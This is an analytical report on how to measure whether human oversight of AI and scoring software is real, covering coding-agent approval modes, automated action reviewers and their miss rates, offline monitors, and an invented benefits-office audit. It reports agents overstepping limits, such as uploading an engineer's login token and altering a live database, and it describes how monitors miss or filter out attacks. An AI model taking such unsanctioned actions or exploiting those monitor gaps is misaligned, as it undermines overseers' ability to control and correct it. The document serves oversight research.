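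With auto mode on, the user normally hears about an action only if the program blocks it and Claude cannot find another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The program therefore selects what the user reviews, much as the surveillance tower does for border agents. A person who sees two prompts a day may read them more carefully than one who sees two hundred. The seeded test can't confirm this, because its testers saw ordinary prompts throughout.

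### From approving to interrupting

Many people had stopped approving individual actions before Anthropic changed the default. According to Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

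Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from checking each step to watching for when they are needed. That could well be better supervision. Someone who has seen hundreds of sessions may recognise within seconds that the agent is editing the wrong file, and a programmer who isn't clicking "allow" all day has more attention for the work itself.

The same figures could also mean less supervision. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, each turn contains more actions, and interruptions can rise per turn while falling per hour. Suppose a beginner's turns last one minute and an expert's last three. In an hour of agent work, the beginner interrupts 5 percent of 60 turns, or three times, while the expert interrupts 9 percent of 20 turns, or 1.8 times.

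Only some interruptions are corrections. When Anthropic had Claude sort a large sample of interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting something in 32 percent of them. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct Claude in about 3 percent of turns.

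Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that new users approve more actions because the original settings required them to. The comparison is also between different people. Everyone in the data on automatic approval had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions used the tool very heavily and may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Following the same people from their first session would remove that difference.

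At Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have intervened less because there was less to correct. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so if neither it nor the employee noticed an error, the task would count as a success that needed little intervention.

To decide between the two readings, an auditor needs to know what share of harmful actions users catch under each way of working. She could plant harmful actions in sessions without prompts, inside a copy of the project, and record how many the user stops. She should count an interruption as a catch only if it comes before the damage. A user can step in while a redesign goes wrong over twenty minutes, but a command that deletes a shared folder finishes before anyone can read it. She could also use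 the log to check whether the session was visible on the user's screen, since users can't interrupt a harmful action they don't see.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's researchers supervise agents this way on work that shapes future models. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (September 2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from 1 percent in March. People and AI collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work.

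Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, writes that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise, and collaborates if it does large pieces of the work under close human direction. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

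"Led" describes how much of a task Claude carries out but doesn't specify who has decision authority. A researcher who asks Claude why a training run is slow has chosen the question and may reject the answer. The definition requires her to supervise but sets no minimum, so Claude has led the task whether she checks every step or accepts the result without reading it.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's general conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

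### More code than anyone can read

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from the company's revised filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). A few months earlier, the increase was eightfold, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

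A rough calculation shows what this does to review. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer contributed 100 lines a day, and that a colleague can read 300 lines an hour carefully enough to find mistakes. With two hours a day for review and one colleague's work to check, the same arithmetic as for Cigna's doctors gives these limits:

| Output compared with 2024 | Lines per day | Time to read them all | Share read in two hours |
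|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 20 minutes | 100% |
| 8 times | 800 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 75% |
| 45 times | 4,500 | 15 hours | 13% |

To finish all 4,500 lines in her two hours, she would have to read one every 1.6 seconds, not much longer than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a whole claim. The conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of two or three. But the amount of code is a crude measure of what needs checking, because some of the lines may be routine tests or generated files that nobody would have read anyway.

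Individual actions are harder still to review. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Looking at each one for a second would take a person more than eight hours. Software screens every action before it takes effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, which is about 21,000 blocks, or roughly 690 a day. At five minutes each, seven or eight people could investigate every block.

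But the block rate measures how often an automated reviewer overrides the agents, so it doesn't show how much harm the reviewer misses. In an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, a billion decisions would produce four million false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the block rate. The two rates must come from different software, settings or ways of counting.

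### Samples and plans

In a 2026 incident involving the UK's AI Security Institute, a human reviewer stopped an agent's harmful code change. If people can read only some of the code, the institution has to choose which parts they review.

Reviewing a random sample of changes is simplest, but it works better for measuring quality than for stopping harm. If reviewers read 5 percent of changes and notice 80 percent of the serious faults in them, they stop 4 percent of all serious faults. They can still use the sample to tell whether faults are becoming more common, provided faults aren't very rare. If an auditor checks a random 3,000 of the actions that Anthropic's screening allowed and finds nothing harmful, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand is harmful. For a billion actions, that means fewer than about a million. A company gets more protection by reading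 every change to a few critical parts of the system, such as the code that controls passwords or payments, and sampling the rest. At an AI company, the critical parts should include the code that trains and monitors models, because a change there can affect who controls the next system.

Reviewing plans lets people influence the direction of the work before the agent has written thousands of lines that they would be reluctant to discard. A plan for a week of agent work may fit on two pages, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people think about what they read. But people may reject a plan only because they changed their minds, so the rate doesn't show how many bad plans they catch. An auditor could measure that by planting faults in plans, as she would in benefit recommendations.

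An agent may also depart from a plan that a person has approved. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live database. The post attributes such actions to an agent taking initiative in ways the user never intended, and no reviewer would have found them in the plan. A person or program has to compare the agent's actions with the approved plan.

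### Checking the automated reviewer

Anthropic uses Claude to review all proposed code changes, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents and found that Claude would have caught about a third of them. That is a useful gain, since those bugs had escaped every check in place at the time. The figure doesn't measure Claude's catch rate for bugs in general, because it leaves out bugs that people or tests had already stopped.

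Auto mode checks actions instead of finished code. It allows edits within the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without review. For most other actions, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons at length before deciding whether to block it. This second look cut the false alarm rate on harmless actions from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but raised the miss rate on real cases of overreach from 6.6 to 17 percent. There were only 52 such cases, so the 17 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

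In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. A user who remembers what she meant is better placed to catch such errors if she reads the approval prompt. Anthropic called the program a poor substitute for careful human review of critical systems, and it still recommended that people check high-stakes changes themselves when it later made auto mode the default.

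The program sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive one could not lead the program to approve a bad command. The program missed more cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Lane and colleagues found that written rationales made human evaluators more likely to follow an AI. A company could protect its human reviewers in the same way by showing them the agent's explanation only after they have decided whether to approve the command.

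People still influence what an automated reviewer blocks, mostly by writing its rules. Auto mode comes with more than twenty default rules, such as those against disabling logs or sending internal data elsewhere, and customers can edit the defaults. Like the officials who set the points for Poland's job centres, whoever writes a default rule affects far more actions than any user will approve by hand. An auditor should ask who can change the rules and whether anyone reruns old cases to see what a change would have let through.

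An automated reviewer is in some ways easier to test than an official because it doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment, its catch rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode with synthetic examples. It then strengthened auto mode and had Apollo test it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. People and programs generated those attacks to simulate how an agent might misbehave. If the agent and its reviewer are versions of the same model, they may share a blind spot that the attacks don't test.

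Anthropic and OpenAI also use synthetic attacks to test the monitors that read records of their agents' work afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of this monitoring from what the two companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but later filters can discard a flagged record before a person sees it. If monitors flag 90 percent of attacks and the filters pass on half of those, human reviewers see only 45 percent of the attacks and miss the other 55 percent, even if they judge every record they receive correctly.

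## How to audit where influence lies

Most agencies that use scoring software publish even less about their oversight than the AI companies do. An auditor has to combine several kinds of evidence to find out who decides in such an agency, because an override rate, a time log and a test with planted errors each leave out something important.

The eight steps below are this report's own proposal. People have tried most of them somewhere, but no published audit appears to have included all eight at one institution.

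| Step | What the auditor does | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Map the pipeline | Lists the people and software that shape a case, from agenda to appeal | Researchers who studied Poland's job centres |
| 2. State rival accounts | Writes down who might be deciding and what each account predicts | Political scientists who trace decisions |
| 3. Collect logs | Copies records of what the official saw, opened and chose, with times | Makers of coding agents |
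| 4. Check whether review was possible | Compares the official's time, information and authority with what a careful review needs | Reporters who studied Cigna's denials, for time only |
| 5. Plant errors | Measures the catch rate and the false alarm rate | Airports, and Anthropic for coding agents |
| 6. Hide the recommendation in random cases, where lawful | Measures how far it changes decisions | Dane County's bail court |
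| 7. Trace a sample of decisions | Follows each one through drafts, logs and messages | Lawyers in the humanities grants case |
| 8. Report by stage | Says who has influence at each stage, for each kind of case | Nobody, as a full audit |

### Before the tests

People may review cases in the same queue differently depending on what the AI recommends. An auditor should therefore separate cases by recommendation, and by anything else that might change how people handle them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports what the British regulator learned from employers, describes software that sorts job applicants into red, amber and green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but in practice studied the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. An average over all applicants would show a fair amount of review, even though the red ones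 got almost none.

An auditor should list the possible explanations of who influences decisions before seeing any results, so that she can't choose an explanation to fit them. The list should include people who don't handle individual cases. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority, gives the example of an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers. The intermediary tells both the designers of its algorithm and its human assessors not to favour policyholders too often. If they obey, whoever gave that instruction has more influence than the assessors or the software.

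Collecting logs means monitoring staff, who have good reason to object. Monitoring can also change what the auditor is trying to measure, as it did at the Allegheny hotline, where some workers agreed with the tool because they feared seeming not to use it. British guidance that Data Protection Report summarised in 2019 said reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system.

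The auditor can protect officials by keeping their names to herself. The office would learn that two of its ten officials catch almost nothing, but not which two, and it could offer training to all ten. She should agree these terms with staff representatives beforehand, keep the results out of pay and promotion, and delete the raw logs once others have checked her analysis. In a very small team, colleagues may still guess who is who, so she should publish only the team's combined result.

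### Could anyone have reviewed the cases?

An auditor can discount some approvals without testing them, because the reviewer lacked the time, the information or the right to say no. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests asking whether assessors have more information than the algorithm, whether they can obtain it if not, and how they can go against the result. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the authority had developed its guidelines by July 2025.

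A court in Los Angeles provides an example of this check. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the company that bought the debt can ask to win by default judgment, without a contest. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys spend four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Law students the researchers trained to apply written guidelines needed 14.1 minutes. If the attorneys needed as long, they could fully check at most 28 percent of requests in the time they now spend. Experienced attorneys are probably faster than the students, which would make the true limit higher.

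The researchers also drew a random sample of 92 requests. The court had rejected none of them, although six had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.

A court that caught 40 percent of such defects would still miss six in a row about 5 percent of the time, so six misses show only that the catch rate was probably below 40 percent. An auditor with so few natural errors should publish the full range of plausible catch rates, then plant more errors to narrow it.

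### Planting errors without rewarding overrides

Once an institution publishes its override rate, a manager may be tempted to raise it. If he tells every official to override at least 10 percent of recommendations, an official can comply by rejecting every tenth one without reading the file. She will then reject about 10 percent of the software's wrong recommendations and about 10 percent of its correct ones, so her sensitivity, the measure of how well she tells the two apart, is zero.

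The auditor can detect this only if she plants correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) calculates how many of each a test needs. In its example, the standard error of the sensitivity estimate is about 0.25 with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 cuts it to 0.16. The extra correct cases help because a reviewer who seldom rejects correct work produces few false alarms to count.

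People can game every other measure too. Officials can leave files open to lengthen their review times, and an agency that tests itself can choose easy errors, warn its staff or repeat the test until it gets the result it wants. An outsider should therefore choose the errors, keep the list of planted files, publish the plan before the test begins and report every round. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, notes that the same public body may both justify and scrutinise a system, and recommends recording who does each. That record helps readers judge a self-audit but does not make the auditor independent.

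Some decisions are too rare for these methods. A ministry that closes one local office a year can't hide the AI's advice in half of its closures. It can ask the responsible official to record her own view before she reads the advice, and it can keep every draft so that an auditor can trace the decision afterwards. It can also have officials work through invented closures in which some of the AI's advice contains a planted fault. Gan and Gan describe a similar practice in American rules that require nuclear reactor operators to practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. The exercises would show whether officials can find such faults, but an auditor would still need to trace the real closure to establish what happened in it.

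### A ladder for approvers

This version of Arnstein's ladder places approvers by their effective authority and has seven rungs.

| Rung | What the approver does in practice | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare signature | Signs without the information needed to judge the case | She has no access to the file, or never opens it |
| 2. Informed signature | Sees the case but signs nearly anything | She opens files, but most planted errors get through |
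| 3. Objection | Notices problems and reports them, but others decide what to do | Her objections are on record and the outcomes stay the same |
| 4. Error check | Stops clear mistakes and otherwise follows the recommendation | She catches plain errors, but many of her decisions change when she can't see the recommendation |
| 5. Own judgement | Decides each case on its merits | She also catches errors of judgement, and hiding the recommendation changes little, or she can justify the changes from the file |
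| 6. Say over the rules | Gets rules, cut-offs or screens changed | Dated changes to the software follow from her refusals |
| 7. Control of the agenda and the tool | Chooses which cases arrive, sets the rules and can switch the tool off | She has signed the decisions on case selection and cut-offs, and has stopped the tool in a drill |

Michael McDonald, whose name was on the letters cancelling humanities grants, was on rung 3 for the grants he tried to save. If the patients suing Cigna are right, its doctors were on rung 1.

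Rungs 6 and 7 concern earlier stages of the pipeline, so a person can be on them without approving any cases. The Polish officials who set the scoring formula had most of the powers on rung 7 but didn't sign any individual profiles. An auditor should therefore give each group of staff one rung for individual cases and another for the rules. She should also report the measurements next to each rung, because the boundaries between rungs are matters of judgement. The highest rung is not the goal for everyone, since a benefits official who could rewrite the eligibility rules on her own would have more power than the law gives her.

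### An audit of 10,000 claims

In an invented example, a ministry hires an auditor to study an office where five officials decide disability claims with the help of software. Over ten weeks, the software recommends granting 5,500 claims and refusing 4,500. In 6,000 of the 10,000 claims, the decision depends mainly on records, such as dates of employment. The other 4,000 are medical claims, which depend on how much an illness limits the claimant.

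The auditor starts with three possible decision-makers: the officials, as the rules require; the ministry, through the cut-off it set in the software; and the office manager, through his instructions to staff.

She first checks whether review was possible. After letters, calls and meetings, each official has three and a half hours a day for reading, or 875 hours for the whole office over the ten weeks. That allows five and a quarter minutes per claim. Experienced colleagues need four minutes to read a record claim carefully and ten for a medical claim. The officials could have read every record claim and 71 percent of the medical ones properly, so the workload alone doesn't show whether they did. The log gives more reason for suspicion, because officials spent an average of five minutes on each kind of claim.

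Next, she hides the recommendation on 1,000 randomly chosen claims, and experts recheck these claims before any letter goes out. On the other 9,000 claims, the officials override 540 recommendations, or 6 percent. She also adds 200 copies of closed claims to the queue, half with correct recommendations and half with wrong ones. A typical wrong recommendation is to refuse a claim because a document is missing when it is attached. The officials catch 82 of the 100 wrong recommendations, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points, and reject 4 of the 100 correct ones.

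These officials' decisions match the software's recommendation in 94 percent of claims when they can see it and in 80 percent when they can't. Seeing it therefore raises agreement by 14 points, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it changed the outcome of at least about one claim in seven, even though the officials seem to check the software carefully.

Both results could be right if the officials accept good advice and reject bad advice, or if they check some things and take others on trust. The auditor notices that all her planted errors concerned records, so she runs another round with 200 medical claims. In one, the software has rated a claimant as able to walk a mile, although he uses a wheelchair according to his medical report. This time the officials catch only 23 of 100 errors. She then divides all her results by type of claim.

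| | Record claims | Medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 5% | 7.5% |
| Average review time | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time a careful review takes | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Planted errors caught | 82 of 100 (±8 points) | 23 of 100 (±8 points) |
| Correct recommendations rejected in the test | 4 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Agreement when officials see the recommendation | 95% | 92.5% |
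| Agreement when they do not | 92% | 62% |
| Effect of seeing the recommendation | 3 points (±2) | 30.5 points (±5) |

The conflict came from averaging two kinds of work. The officials largely decide record claims themselves but mostly follow the software on medical claims. Anyone who relied on override rates would have concluded the opposite, because officials override medical recommendations more often.

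The auditor still wants to know why the officials miss the medical errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, compares neutral and "explicit-audit" conditions. She borrows the idea for a training session, where she gives the officials 50 new medical errors mixed in with correct files, allows ten minutes for each file and asks them to look for mistakes. They catch 36 of the 50, or 72 percent, with a margin of error of 12 points. So they can recognise most such errors when they have time and know to look, and more medical training is not the most urgent remedy.

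The auditor traces 40 refused medical claims to find out who has the influence that the officials lack. In 25 of them, the official never opened the medical report. She also finds an email in which the manager told staff to leave the medical score alone unless a claimant had complained. Officials overrode 15 percent of medical recommendations in the month before the email and 8 percent in the month after, and the software did not change in between. That fits the account in which the manager decides, although he decided only how staff should treat the score. The ministry had decided what the score would be by setting the cut-off.

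Her report therefore places the officials on rung 5 for individual record claims and rung 2 for individual medical claims. It places them on rung 3 for the rules, since they have sent the ministry comments for two years and the rules have not changed. Appeals do little to make up for this, because only about 4 percent of refused claimants appeal.

Finally, she asks doctors to judge 400 of the medical claims without telling them which officials saw a recommendation. The doctors agree with 88 percent of the decisions officials made with a recommendation, but only 66 percent of those made without one. They agree with 91 percent of the software's recommendations. The software has made medical decisions much better, and the officials' review of its recommendations has added no measurable improvement.

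### Proposals from 2026

Several groups proposed ways in 2026 to check whether human oversight is real. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. It proposes tracking review time, how often reviewers catch seeded errors, and how often they override or escalate. These measures overlap with much of steps 3 to 5, but none is equivalent to hiding the recommendation, so they would not have revealed how strongly the software influenced the invented office's medical claims.

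Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers with and without the software, and testing the software alone. If an official's evidence is independent of the software's, the square of their combined sensitivity should equal the sum of the squares of their separate sensitivities. An official with a sensitivity of 1.5 who uses software with a sensitivity of 2.0 should therefore reach 2.5, the square root of 1.5² + 2.0². If she reaches only 2.0, she is either relying on the same evidence as the software or deferring to it. This formula holds only if the software gives a graded score. A plain "grant" or "refuse" discards information, so auditors should expect some shortfall in that case.

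Other proposals are about keeping records. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" for members of the public who help shape an AI system. The ledger links each contribution to the change it caused and to a test that anyone can repeat on later versions. It could serve officials equally well. If an official overrides a refusal because the software misread a two-week job, the ledger would link her override to the vendor's correction and to a sample claim that every later version must get right. Rung 6 requires this evidence. The ledger can also record a right to pause part of a system.

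*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a separate monitor for AI agents that would block any action outside limits people had authorised in advance. A named person would then have to approve the restart. This protects human control over the limits, but it doesn't measure whether people review what happens within them.

None of these four papers reports a field trial. Mushkani drew his requirements from documents about four urban planning projects and checked only that the ledger's data format works. Ahn reports no implementation or data. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that this literature also contains little empirical evaluation, seldom specifies human oversight properly, and has no shared measures of accountability.

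The Los Angeles research is the closest thing to a trial. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review real court files with or without recommendations from an AI assistant, which cited the passages it relied on. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. They made some mistakes by following its recommendations, but they caught most of its errors.

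The evidence on the most serious defects is thin. Each group of students did 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright. Students without the assistant rejected 8 and students with it rejected 9. Both groups did far better than the court, which had rejected none of the six cases. The students had up to ten minutes per case and knew that they were in a study, so this result can't show how the court's own staff would use the assistant.

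A smaller set of experiments suggests that easier measures, such as surveys of reviewers, can mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An agency that surveyed its reviewers after a similar redesign might mistake their greater speed and confidence for better oversight.

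### Keeping the rules and delegating the cases

If the doctors are correct that the software in the invented office is right about 91 percent of medical claims and officials alone are right about 66 percent, more human influence could mean more disabled people wrongly refused support. One could argue that an agency should therefore let human influence shrink wherever the AI decides better, and that an auditor who treats every loss of influence as a fault is measuring the wrong thing.

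Some evidence supports removing human reviewers. In Los Angeles, the AI assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements tested. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which wants human intervention to be meaningful, also accepts that people have biases an algorithm may lack. But students working with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven. So a court that removed its reviewers might lose a little accuracy, and it would have nobody to notice if the assistant got worse.

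A common reply is that people can delegate individual cases and keep authority over the goals and rules. The ICO says a person has made the decision if a business chooses in advance which payment cards it takes and software accepts or rejects cards accordingly. But if a lettings platform uses software to assess from someone's past behaviour whether to let them rent an expensive property, the ICO counts the software as making the decision.

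The business knows what its rule will do to every card. Likewise, a ministry that orders its software to refuse anyone with less than two years of contributions knows which claimants will be refused. But a ministry that approves a model with hundreds of inputs can't foresee which claimants the model will refuse. Before approving the model, it can learn more by running it on past claims, reading a sample of the refusals and comparing several cut-offs. Even then, it knows the model's general tendency better than its effect on any one claimant.

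Approval of a rule can also be a formality. A committee may approve a new cut-off as quickly as an official signs a letter, and its decision affects thousands of people. To test whether the committee checks what it approves, an auditor can run an exercise in which it receives a paper that misstates how many refusals a cut-off would cause, with the correct figures in an annex. The auditor should also ask who sits on the committee. In Poland, ministry staff controlled the rules, and parliament did not know about their most important adjustment.

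Over time, people who delegate work can also forget how to do it. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that choose how much practice to give their human checkers. A better automated checker raised the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it worked. But the organisation then stopped routine practice, so when the checker failed, its people at first caught only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent in the organisation with the weaker checker. The nearest real-world evidence they cite comes from colonoscopy. In procedures done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4 percent of the time before their clinics introduced an AI aid and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall.

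The invented office could delegate some of its decisions and still avoid most of these problems. If the software's 5,500 recommendations to grant took effect automatically, the officials would have almost twelve minutes for each of the 4,500 recommended refusals, which is enough to read a medical report. They could also decide a random 5 percent of all claims without seeing a recommendation, which would maintain their skill at judging claims and let the auditor measure the software's influence continuously. However, hardly anyone would notice a wrong grant. Such an error costs public money but doesn't leave a disabled person without support.

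Parliament or an accountable minister should openly decide whether this trade-off is acceptable, because that is a political choice. The office had already delegated its medical claims, but it did so through a manager's email, while every letter still carried an official's signature.

### Commissioning an audit and acting on it

An agency can commission such an audit itself and has the easiest access, but the agencies with most to hide are the least likely to do so. Other bodies, such as a national audit office, a parliamentary committee, a court or a data protection regulator, therefore need the power to order one. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), asked for a plan covering automated selection of people as risks. One expectation of the Dutch tax administration in the annex, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*,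 is that selection may significantly affect a person only after meaningful human intervention. An audit with planted errors could check whether such a plan works. Britain may get a similar opportunity, since according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, which could require such tests.

The auditor needs the logs from the start of the pipeline, the case files under a duty of confidentiality, and the instructions and targets that managers give to staff. She also needs a working copy of each version of the software, and the agency should secure this access in the contract, before the vendor can claim trade secrecy. For the tests, she needs permission to insert test files and hide recommendations, and a manager who can stop a test if it puts a claimant at risk. Journalists and claimants' groups without this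 access can still demand it, and they can calculate the number of decisions per staff hour, as reporters could with Cigna.

An agency should decide before the audit what it will do if the results are bad. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend setting concrete failure thresholds at which an organisation must withdraw a system. Someone also needs the power to act on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives a hiring example in which the person assessing an applicant can ignore the AI's evaluation, while overseers of the whole system can switch the evaluation off for everyone. In the benefits office, an official could ignore the medical score on one claim, and a named senior official could remove the score from every screen.

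If the auditor finds ceremonial approval, the agency should first stop calling the decisions human. The ICO said employers in this position can either provide meaningful review for every candidate or treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards. An agency that chooses review should give its officials the time, documents and authority they lacked, then repeat the test with new errors. It should not punish them for signing as they were told to. In the invented office, the agency should withdraw the manager's instruction before retraining the staff.

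People who have already received a decision need a remedy too. According to the log, officials signed 900 medical refusals without opening the medical report. Reviewing these at ten minutes each would take 150 hours, or less than two working weeks of the five officials' reading time. The office should reopen those files itself, because the claimants can't know that nobody read their reports.
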